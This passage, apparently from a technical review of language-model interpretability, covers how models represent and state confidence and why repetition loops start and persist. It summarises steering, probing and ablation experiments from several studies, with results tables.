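| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
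| Answered correctly | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Answered wrongly | 13.7% | 43.1% |

With the high-confidence edit, Gemma answered many more questions and got about half of the additional ones right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The edit therefore made Gemma answer questions on which it was less reliable but still had some relevant information.

It is less clear whether the edit worked by changing confidence. Because m includes the probability of abstaining, the steering vector may partly encode a preference for answering over abstaining. It probably encodes confidence too, since the two groups of questions differed more in confidence in the best answer (0.64 vs. 0.29) than in confidence in abstaining (0.12 vs. 0.27).

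Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence between answering and abstaining, and 26 per cent to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the shift as the change in m, and under greedy decoding Gemma abstains exactly when m is negative. The 67 per cent figure therefore can't distinguish a change in confidence from a change in the decision.

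Steering along directions that have little to do with a model's confidence in an answer can also change whether it abstains. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. Steering with the direction for one reason also affected abstention for the others, which suggests that the directions share a component. Editing that component could make a model abstain more often without making it less confident.

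The influence of confidence also depends on the instructions. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained more as they raised the threshold, and its confidence from the first round still predicted which questions it skipped. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one.

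#### Is stated confidence about being right?

In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence, then told them they could withhold the answer. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating scale, stated confidence predicted the decision whether to withhold better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For calibrated token probabilities, the difference was close to zero.

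That difference could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60 per cent, its ratings would perfectly predict whether it answered, however poorly they predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that calibrated token probabilities could explain. In four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether it was correct (0.49).

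Kumaran interprets the remainder as a separate signal of how ready the model is to commit to its answer. A single noisy estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern if the model used it for both its rating and its decision. The noise would then affect both, so the noise in the rating would predict the decision but not correctness.

The activations also predicted whether the model would abstain much better than they predicted whether its answer was correct. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, although the prompt had not yet mentioned abstaining, while a probe for correctness at the same position reached 0.66. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed the model's later decisions. This is better evidence that confidence influences abstention than the earlier steering experiment, because the direction came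 from a stage when the model had no option to abstain.

### Where the stated number comes from

When a model is asked to state its confidence in an answer, it could assess the answer then, or it could reuse an assessment it made while processing the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* Their prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer and finally "Confidence:". The model can't attend to later positions, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow it. If editing that activation changes the rating in the intended direction, the model must have computed something related to confidence before the request for a rating.

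Steering at the line break raised and lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

The researchers then tested whether the activation at the line break was enough to restore a rating. They replaced the vectors of the answer tokens with averages so that Gemma could no longer assess the answer, and its rating fell to the lowest class. Putting back the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, partly restored the rating, while putting back the activation at the next token did not restore it at all.

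The line-break activation might still have carried the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers copied the activation from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, and the high rating fell. Copying in the other direction raised a low rating. These changes were larger than those from copying between questions with similar ratings, so the activation carried confidence that could transfer to a different question.

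To trace how the information travelled, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, 12 layers at a time, and counted how often the rating changed. They used a shorter prompt for this test that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed at the peak | Layers at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
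| Final colon to question and answer | about 10% | no clear peak |
| Final colon to the token after the line break | about 10% | no clear peak |

Information about the answer therefore seems to reach the line break first and the final colon several layers later. Blocking the final colon's direct connection to the question and answer had no more effect than blocking its connection to an irrelevant token, so the colon takes little directly from them. But blocking the route through the line break left about four in five ratings unchanged, so that can't be the only route. In the longer prompt, blocking the final colon's attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the more than 100 tokens between them.

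Steering, patching and swaps also worked at the line break in Qwen2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect there. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swaps worked, but replacing the line-break activation with an average had little effect. The researchers attribute this to copies of the information elsewhere in the model's reasoning.

In Gemma, six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, and the line-break activation explained a further 38 per cent. Edits at the last position before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the first answer token, didn't change the rating. In the abstention experiment, steering at the equivalent position had a large effect. These results are compatible because the rating prompt already contained the answer, so an edit before it couldn't change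 which answer Gemma gave. As with the truth probes, information that a probe could read didn't always affect the output. Probes could read confidence at the token after the line break, but edits there had no effect.

#### How far can the number move?

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used steering to move models' stated confidence across most of its range. They asked models how confident they were of answering a question correctly, without asking for the answer, and applied a steering vector at each new token. The vector was the difference between average activations for high and low stated confidence. The table gives the average stated confidence, in per cent, on trivia questions.

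| Relative dose | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 34.5 | 17.8 | 45.5 |
| −0.25 | 42.8 | 30.6 | 55.5 |
| 0 | 56.2 | 48.1 | 60.6 |
| 0.25 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.75 | 94.5 | 87.7 | 67.8 |

These edits changed the model's stated confidence regardless of how likely the model was to be right. To make the stated confidence more accurate, Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate that likelihood, then chose the steering strength that would make the stated confidence match the estimate. This cut the calibration error by a factor of four to seven. It did not improve the answers, which the models produced in a separate, unedited run.

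Miao and Ungar argue that models represent accuracy and stated confidence along nearly perpendicular directions, because the cosine similarity between their probes for the two was below 0.04. But as Emneby and colleagues showed with birth years, a probe's direction can differ greatly from the one the model uses. When Miao and Ungar instead compared directions computed from mean differences in Qwen2.5 7B, the similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. The relationship therefore depends on the task and on how researchers find the directions.

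### How reasoning text affects confidence

The text a model writes also influences its confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, collected reasoning from seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each piece of reasoning and recorded the probability of the option the model chose. They then used regression to identify phrases that predicted this probability. In a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, "looking" and "option" predicted high confidence, and "really stuck" predicted low confidence. Phrases that predicted confidence were often poor predictors of correctness.

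To test whether the phrases affected confidence, the researchers told the models to avoid the five that most strongly predicted high confidence. Calibration error fell in six of the seven models. But it also fell in five models when they were told to use the same phrases, which would be unexpected if the phrases made the models overconfident. Calibration error depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and the prompts changed both. In Qwen2.5, for example, accuracy rose from 27 to 50 per cent when the model was told to avoid the phrases. The instructions may therefore have changed the reasoning in other ways.

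A more direct test lowered the logits of the phrases while the models wrote. With a mild penalty, calibration error fell in several models and accuracy mostly held steady. Banning the phrases entirely gave less consistent results and sometimes reduced accuracy a lot. The wording of the reasoning therefore probably does influence token probabilities, although the evidence for any particular phrase is weak. (Repetition can also raise predictive confidence, which matters for repetition loops.)

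A model's stated confidence may depend less on its reasoning than on the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer immediately, with an empty reasoning section. Across questions, the confidence it stated without reasoning correlated at 0.90 with the confidence it stated after reasoning. Its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67 per cent of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. For this model, the prompt largely determined both the answer and the stated confidence.

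### Does changing confidence change the answer?

A change in predictive confidence can leave greedily decoded text the same, as happened with the entropy neurons. Editing activations along a direction that predicts correctness might have more effect. Yadav and colleagues tested this on LLaDA, using the probe that had ranked its answers better than token probabilities did. They added the probe's direction to the activations of every answer token, scaled to shift the probe's score before the sigmoid by between −4 and 4.

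With the text held fixed, pushing LLaDA's activations towards "correct" slightly lowered the log-probability of the answer it had already given, by 0.0016 per unit of dose. Pushes of the same size in random directions raised it by a smaller amount. Over the whole range of doses, the push towards "correct" lowered the answer's probability by only about 1 per cent. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers, and the probability of the correct answer did not measurably change. When LLaDA generated new answers to 100 questions under the same edit, its accuracy did not measurably change either.

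Yadav and colleagues conclude that the direction affects the model's confidence in its answer but not whether the answer is correct. But the effect on confidence is very small, and their 100 questions are too few to rule out a change in accuracy of a few percentage points. They also steered only along the probe's direction, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that a direction closer to the mean difference might have had a larger effect.

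Steering a model's stated confidence can make its answers less accurate. When Miao and Ungar had models solve a problem and rate their confidence in the same response, accuracy fell further the more the steering shifted the rating. The steering acted on every new token, so it could interfere with the solution as well as the rating.

The causal evidence is therefore strongest for stated confidence, where steering, patching and swaps give consistent results and the effects appear in several models. Internal confidence very probably influences abstention too, but the steering evidence comes from Gemma models, and only the follow-up used a direction derived without an option to abstain. So far, the evidence shows only that internal confidence predicts whether an answer is correct. Raising it can make a model attempt more questions, and so get more of them right, but no edit described here changed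 wrong answers to correct ones more often than it changed correct answers to wrong ones.

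## Why does a repetition loop keep going once it has started?

A repetition loop usually keeps going because each copy of a phrase becomes input for the next, and more copies make the model more confident in repeating it. Some loops continue without any rise in confidence, because the model keeps returning to the same situation and responding in the same way. Deleting the repeated text removes the cause of a loop driven by rising confidence, but it can prolong the other kind.

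### How one copy leads to the next

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Suppose a model has written "The gate was locked. The gate was". The head finds the first "was" and raises the logit of "locked". If the model writes "locked", the head promotes the full stop and then "The" in the same way, and a third copy begins. When that copy reaches "was", the head has two earlier places to find where "locked" came next.

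Extra copies matter because they take attention away from the rest of the text. In an invented example, a five-token phrase follows 100 unrelated tokens, and each matching position gets 20 times the weight of any other position. After k copies, the share of attention on the matches is

20k / (20k + 100 + 4k)

The pressure to copy grows quickly at first and then levels off, from 16 per cent after one copy to 45 per cent after five and 69 per cent after 20. As it grows, the repeated word's lead over other words widens, so a different word needs a larger push to overtake it.

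*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) drew wide attention by showing that decoding methods that favour the most likely text can produce generic, repetitive output. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) described a feedback effect in which the more often a sentence has appeared in the context, the more likely the model is to produce it again.

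*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) measured this growth over 200 repetitions of a sentence, using the log-odds of continuing, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the next token continues the repetition. The log-odds climbed steeply over the first few repetitions and then mostly rose slowly, reaching 6 in Llama-3.2-3B and 18 in Gemma-2-9B. At those values, the chance that a typical token breaks the repetition is about 1 in 400 for Llama and 1 in 66 million for Gemma.

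A similar effect occurs in speech models that listen and talk at the same time. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes inserting the word "purple", which had not come up before, into what two such models had just said. The more times the word was inserted, the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds. The topic of the conversation can't explain this repetition, because the researchers chose the word.

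### Starting a loop and staying in it

Sampling doesn't always break a loop. Top-p sampling, a common method, draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.9, a token with a probability above 90 per cent is the only candidate, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding. A loop is locked when there is only one candidate at every position in the repeated phrase. In the same measurements, the median token passed the 90 per cent threshold from the first repetition, but it took 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model, for half of the sentences to lock. Until then, the model could still leave the loop at the tokens it was least certain of.

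Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. Under top-p sampling, the chance of staying for one more token is

ρ = a / (a + e)

where a is the probability of the candidates that continue the loop and e is the probability of those that leave it. Over many tokens this chance compounds. If ρ is 0.99 at every token, a loop has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 more tokens. If ρ is 0.95, the chance is 0.6 per cent.

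They also tested how much a loop depends on its first tokens. In 1,000 continuations of encyclopedia text, they found where each loop began, replaced up to two tokens there with an alternative from the model's top two choices, and regenerated the rest. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent under greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent under sampling. The greedy result is clearer evidence, because under sampling the new random draws alone would have prevented some loops. Many loops therefore depend on one or two close choices, like the forking tokens that can change a final answer.

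Damage to the network makes loops more common. Lee and colleagues pruned the model, removing some of its parts to make it smaller, and then trained it further to help it recover. After this, about 63 per cent of the texts it generated with greedy decoding were repetitive.

### Two routes to the same repeated text

Different processes inside a model can produce the same repeated text. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave the first 50 characters of 16,000 texts to Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, and decoded greedily. The output became repetitive in 82 per cent of cases. For each repeated phrase, they built a second prompt containing only that phrase, written twice. Both prompts produced the same loop, so the researchers could compare how the model produced it in each case.

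The model gave the repeated phrase a high probability from the start when it followed natural text. When the prompt was only the phrase itself, the probability began much lower and rose steeply, until it was close to 1 in both conditions. The initial gap is partly due to the study's design. Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural prompts that led to repetition, whereas they started the other condition with a single copy of the phrase, which does little to make repetition likely.

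The loops also differed in which attention heads promoted them. The researchers converted each head's output into logits and compared the token that would continue the loop with the most likely alternative. Two heads favoured the continuing token in both conditions, but after natural text their effect peaked only once the context contained two copies of the phrase. This suggests that a loop can begin for other reasons and then continue through copying. Nearly all heads favoured the continuing token at least slightly in natural loops, whereas in loops that began from the bare phrase, most heads were neutral and a few favoured the alternative more strongly with each cycle.

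The growing opposition resembles the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found, but Mahaut and Franzon did not test what the opposing heads respond to. They also did not ablate any heads, so their results show which token each head favours but not whether the loop needs that head. In the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, both kinds of loop relied on the same two heads.

Top-p sampling affected the two kinds of loop differently. When the prompt already contained several copies of the phrase, loops that began from the bare phrase mostly kept the same wording, even at high values of p. Natural loops often switched to repeating something else, so a researcher who checks only whether the original phrase has disappeared could count a new loop as a success.

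### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often loop as they do. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine of these models on problems from AIME, a maths contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

Under greedy decoding, larger models looped less often. Among Qwen models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the looping rate was 76 per cent with 1.5 billion parameters, 49 per cent with 7 billion and 37 per cent with 32 billion. Distilled models, which are trained on the output of another model (the teacher), could loop far more than their teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 per cent. A distilled model that had learned its teacher's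 probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

Models also usually looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of attempts at the hardest problems and 13 per cent of attempts at the easiest. Two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, apparently because they often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Raising the temperature largely stopped the loops, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

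#### How a learning error becomes a loop

Suppose a teacher takes the right next step in a proof with probability 1 − p and restates an earlier fact with probability p. The right step is one of n possibilities, all equally common in training, and the student can't tell which one a given problem needs. If the student gives probability q₀ to restating and q_i to step i, its average training loss is

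L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ_i log q_i

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the overall frequencies in its training data, so q₀ = p and each q_i = (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the right step 70 per cent of the time, but the student gives each possible step only 14 per cent. It gives restating 30 per cent, so greedy decoding picks restating. Restating makes no progress, so the next choice is much the same and the student restates again.

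Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small transformer trained to walk through a graph. The path led from a start node to a junction with five branches, one of which contained the goal. At each node, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal 5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the branches were shorter, the model learned to pick the right one and the loops disappeared.

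A higher temperature reduced the looping but did not correct the error. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 reached the goal 72 per cent of the time, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

Loops also appeared in another version of the task, where nothing was hard to learn. The training walks picked a branch at random and, if it was wrong, returned to the start and picked again. The model learned almost equal probabilities for the five branches, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. The branch it ranked first was the same on 80 per cent of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding kept sending it down the same wrong branches. The branch it ranked second was the same on 60 per cent of them, even though greedy decoding never took that branch, so the model was not just repeating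 its own past actions. Accuracy was 44 per cent under greedy decoding and about 99 per cent with sampling, and walks at temperature 1 were as short as the teacher's. Training the model on walks that slightly favoured untried branches ended the greedy loops.

#### When confidence grows

Neither learning error requires the model to become more confident as the loop continues. In the first graph task, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant or drifted down over successive visits. But when Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand a pure loop, that probability rose towards 1 in most walks. The added examples were too rare to noticeably change the model's behaviour at the start of a walk, but they taught it that once a walk has looped, it tends to keep looping.

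In two responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the top token's probability also rose towards 1 after the final loop began. The researchers then cut both responses short and had the model's teacher, QwQ-32B, continue them. When they cut one response just as its final loop began, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations avoided the loop. When they cut the other after many repeated mistakes, all five got stuck in the same loop as the student. With sampling at temperature 0.7 from that second point, the teacher made progress in 34 of 50 attempts and the student in 10. A better model can therefore also get stuck when the text already loops, but it is more likely to get out.

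#### Where the attention goes

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) explains why loops persist through attention. In the models they examined, most attention went to the first few tokens of the text and to roughly the last 128. Once a repeated phrase fills that recent stretch, the model's attention to recent text goes to copies of the phrase. As a loop continued, repeated tokens attracted more attention and the entropy of the predictions fell towards zero. Activations at the same word in successive copies also became almost identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. However, they observed the attention without changing it, so it could be a consequence of the loop as well as a cause.

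They also found that reasoning often goes in circles before it repeats word for word. The sentences differ in wording, but their activations fall into the same few clusters. A detector based on activations caught 64 to 76 per cent of loops of repeated statements before the exact repetition began, but it also wrongly flagged 24 to 34 per cent of normal texts.

Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size or distillation. Their benchmark has 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division and logic puzzles. They count repeated digits separately from repeated statements, and their results for two model families suggest that combining these counts hides a pattern.

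| Model | Repeated statements | Repeated digits |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |

Pipis and colleagues found that loops of repeated statements were less common in larger models in both families. In Qwen3, however, loops of digits became more common with size, so the total rate of looping didn't improve. One distilled 8-billion-parameter model looped less than the standard Qwen3 model of the same size, so distillation doesn't always make a model prone to loops. But this comparison doesn't test the argument from learning errors, which compares a student with its own teacher.

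### Breaking a loop without changing the network

If the same network loops in one context and not in another, its weights alone can't explain the loop. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this with agents, which are language models that call software tools. When a call fails, the software running the agent normally adds the call and its error message to the transcript, and the model continues from there.

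In six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, having a failed call in the transcript made the models more likely to repeat it. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that indicated neither success nor failure. He attributes 83 per cent of the increase to the presence of the call itself and only a small part to the message. Moving the failed call further back in the transcript barely reduced the effect, so recency explains little of it.

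Gumaan then let a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters attempt 24 tasks with greedy decoding, under several ways of handling failed calls.

| Handling of a failed call | Runs ending in a loop | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the transcript | 29% | 31% | 42% |
| Kept, with an instruction not to repeat it | 17% | 24% | 58% |
| Deleted | 67% | 80% | 33% |
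| Replaced by a description of the error | 8% | 16% | 33% |
| Kept, but banned at decoding | 12% | 8% | 42% |
| Described and banned | 4% | 7% | 33% |

Deleting the failed call made looping much worse. It restored the exact context that had produced the call, and greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same context. The model therefore made the same call again, with no record that it had failed. This kind of loop doesn't depend on the model copying earlier text or growing more confident with each repetition. With sampling, some of the new attempts would differ.

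The description worked better because it changed the context without including the text of the call. The ban left the context unchanged and stopped the decoder from completing the same call again. Neither helped the model solve more tasks, so a model that leaves a loop may still not produce a useful next step. With 24 tasks, each run accounts for 4 percentage points, and the smaller differences in the table could be chance. The instruction raised task success, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to show that it remedies loops.

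When generating ordinary text, software often penalises tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit however often the token has occurred, while a frequency penalty subtracts more with each occurrence. This difference matters because the log-odds of repeating grow during a loop. A fixed penalty of 1 can't close a gap of 6, but a penalty of 0.5 per occurrence reaches 10 after 20 copies. In ten of the eleven models in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, a presence penalty of 1 left 77 to 100 per cent of the loops locked. A frequency penalty that counted only recent text left 56 to 99 per cent locked, because its count stops growing. A frequency penalty that counted the whole text left none locked by the end.

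Strong penalties also affect words that a text needs to repeat. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes how this damages formatting and fluency, and presents a method that instead lowers a token's logit when the token would continue a sequence that has already appeared. The word "the" can recur without penalty unless it extends a copied passage.

### Repetition without generated tokens in the loop

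Feedback can cause repetition even when it doesn't pass through generated words. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies ELF, a model that begins with random vectors for a whole text, refines them together over 64 steps, and turns them into words only at the end. Each step receives the previous step's estimate of the finished text as extra input, a method called self-conditioning.

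The researchers multiplied this input by a number between 0 and 1 and kept the other settings the same. They measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text, and used a classifier to score grammar out of 100.

| Strength of self-conditioning | Repeated sequences | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 0.09% | 52.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.42% | 59.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.55% | 67.5 |
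| 0.6 | 4.62% | 73.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.76% | 77.1 |
| 1 (normal) | 7.22% | 79.8 |

Switching self-conditioning off nearly eliminated repetition but badly damaged the grammar. The damage itself could explain the drop in repetition, because a text of near-random words would also contain few repeats. However, a separately trained model that had never used self-conditioning also produced almost no repetition, which supports the explanation that removing the feedback caused the drop.

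Repetition seems to need continuing feedback to persist. In a separate set of 100 texts, the model's drafts halfway through the process contained 7.5 per cent repeated sequences on average. When Zhang and colleagues switched off self-conditioning at that point, most of this repetition seems to have disappeared, and the finished texts contained only 0.66 per cent.

They model the feedback as a process that pulls the estimate towards a fixed point. A deviation along direction i shrinks by a factor μ_i at each step, so after k steps it is

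μ_i^k × its original size

If μ is 0.9 in one direction and 0.3 in another, after ten steps 35 per cent of the deviation in the first direction remains and almost none in the second. Most of the remaining deviation therefore ends up in the direction where it shrinks most slowly, and the researchers found that texts whose estimates lay further along that direction contained more repetition.

This suggested subtracting a direction at every step, a milder remedy than removing the feedback. The direction was the difference between the average estimates for highly repetitive and less repetitive texts. Repetition fell from 7.28 to 4.48 per cent with no loss of grammar, but 74 per cent of the texts were still more repetitive than 95 per cent of the news articles used for comparison. The subtracted direction only partly matched the slowest one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so the drop in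 repetition is limited support for the exact model.

### Is the cause the training data or the trained network?

One explanation for repetitive output is repetitive training data. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on parts of five datasets sorted by how repetitive they were. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. To test whether the data caused the repetition, they randomly blocked attention to repeated words during training, and the resulting models produced less repetition. They argue that other explanations, including self-reinforcement, can be explained by repetition in the data.

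The other explanation is that what the network learned in training, including its copying heads, determines whether repetition takes hold. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, looked for evidence of this in 17 existing models. He gave each model 96 random pairs of tokens. The model added the most likely next token to each pair, then he dropped the oldest token and repeated the process. He recorded how often this ended with a single token repeating forever, such as a line break. In eight models, at least 30 per cent of the starts ended this way and at least 30 per cent reached the same final token.

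Four models of 125 to 169 million parameters, all trained on a text collection called The Pile, differed widely in the share of starts that ended at a self-repeating token: 43 per cent for Pythia, 5 per cent for GPT-Neo and zero for RWKV and Mamba. In RWKV, 47 per cent of the starts led most often to a line break, much as in Pythia, but RWKV then moved on to something else. The difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo persisted across model sizes. Both are transformers, so the general type of architecture doesn't explain it.

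Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that his census can't refute Li and colleagues, because they changed the training data and he only compared finished models. Those models also differed in how they split text into tokens, the order of their training data and other training choices. Pythia was the only family trained on The Pile that showed the pattern, so the result may not extend to other data. A version of Pythia trained on The Pile with most duplicates removed gave nearly the same result, but its developers trained it on that smaller collection about one and a half times, which put repetition back.

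The census's biggest limitation for explaining loops is that each model saw only two tokens at a time. Four of six models lost all their self-repeating endpoints when the window grew to 16 tokens, and adding nine tokens of ordinary context could also change the outcome. Most repeated phrases in Mahaut and Franzon's study were around 25 tokens long, far longer than the two-token window. That window also can't contain a growing number of copies, so the census can't detect the self-reinforcement that makes longer loops hard to leave.

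The graph experiments by Pipis and colleagues suggest that both explanations are partly right. With the same architecture, one looping example in a thousand was enough to make confidence grow inside a loop, which supports the data explanation. But the model also returned to the same wrong branches when its training walks had no bias toward doing so, and that tendency must have come from the network or the way it learned. To separate the two explanations in full-sized language models, researchers would need to train several model families on versions of one corpus that differ only in how much text they repeat, then compare the loops the models generate.

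## Which internal edits start or stop repetition?

Researchers have increased and reduced repetition by editing single neurons, attention heads, SAE features and whole directions. Starting repetition is easier than stopping it, because many unrelated disturbances can make a model repeat itself. Most edits that reduced repetition began before a loop formed or just as it was forming. The clearest success in an established loop came from removing the repeated text from the model's key-value cache.

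An edit that prevents loops can be too weak to end one, because a model usually becomes more likely to continue a loop with each copy. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of continuing by 3. Early in a loop, the next repeated token might have a probability of 90 per cent (log-odds of 2.2). The edit cuts this to 31 per cent, so the model will probably write something else. After many copies, the log-odds might be 6, as in Llama-3.2-3B. The same edit then leaves the probability at 95 per cent, and greedy decoding continues the loop.

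### Neurons that respond to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a model repeats itself. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. A text counted as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They defined the onset as the point where the second copy begins, and scored each neuron n by

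Δ_n = (average activity over the 30 tokens after onset) − (average activity over the 30 tokens before it)

The neurons with the highest scores are the "repetition neurons". In Gemma-2B, the activity of the top four kept rising as the repetition continued. In all four models, the last layer had the most repetition neurons, with a second peak in the middle layers.

This method finds neurons that respond to repetition, but they may not cause it. To test whether they do, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new repetitive texts from each model and set the neurons' activity to zero from the onset of repetition. The number of texts with repetition fell by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings. Switching off random neurons reduced repetition less. In one text, Gemma-2B had been listing parts of a home as questions and began repeating "The driveway?" With 600 repetition neurons off, it instead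 wrote a new sentence about what people like in their homes.

At the onset, the text contained only one full copy of the phrase. The test therefore shows that the edit prevents some loops, though most still formed, but not that it could end a loop after 20 copies. The edit also had less effect in Gemma-7B than in Gemma-2B, so larger models may depend less on these neurons.

For the opposite test, the researchers took texts without repetition and added 1 to each repetition neuron's activity from the 51st token onwards. The more neurons they activated, the more texts became repetitive. Sometimes the repetition started after a delay. In a text about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then copied sentences from before the edit. This suggests that the neurons promote copying in general rather than any particular phrase.

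However, activating random neurons also made many texts repetitive, though fewer than activating repetition neurons did. Only the difference between the two groups is evidence that repetition neurons have a special role. Some of the remaining repetition is probably due to damage to the model. Activating 500 repetition neurons in Gemma-2B raised its perplexity on encyclopedia text above 100, which means it predicted each token about as badly as if it were choosing between more than 100 equally likely ones. Steering for an unrelated purpose can also cause repetition. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), strong edits in late layers turned English output into Chinese but also made it more repetitive.

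Editing very few components may sometimes be enough to prevent repetition loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) examines Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when they write long lists. One model looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the constellations. Changing the weights of a few components reduced the loops, although the number of components needed differed between models. Because the changed weights act from the first token, the experiment does not test whether the same change could end a loop that has already started.

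### Removing induction heads

Induction heads are an obvious target because they promote copying. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, removed them from Llama 3.1 8B. To find them, they gave the model random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated four times. They ranked heads by how strongly each attended to earlier copies of the token due next, and selected the top 3 per cent, or 31 of the model's 1,024 heads.

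The researchers then took 100 repetitive texts and removed heads where the repetition began. Removing the top 3 per cent sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts, but removing more brought repetition back. Removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat.

Doan and colleagues infer from this that only a small set of heads is responsible. That would explain why removing more heads brings no further benefit, but not why repetition returns. It more likely returns because removing more heads damages the model, since the pruned model that Lee and colleagues studied also became highly repetitive. Removing random heads may have helped because of when the edit was made. Lee and colleagues prevented many loops by changing one or two tokens where the loops began, so any edit that happens to change a token there could have the same effect. These experiments don't directly test either explanation.

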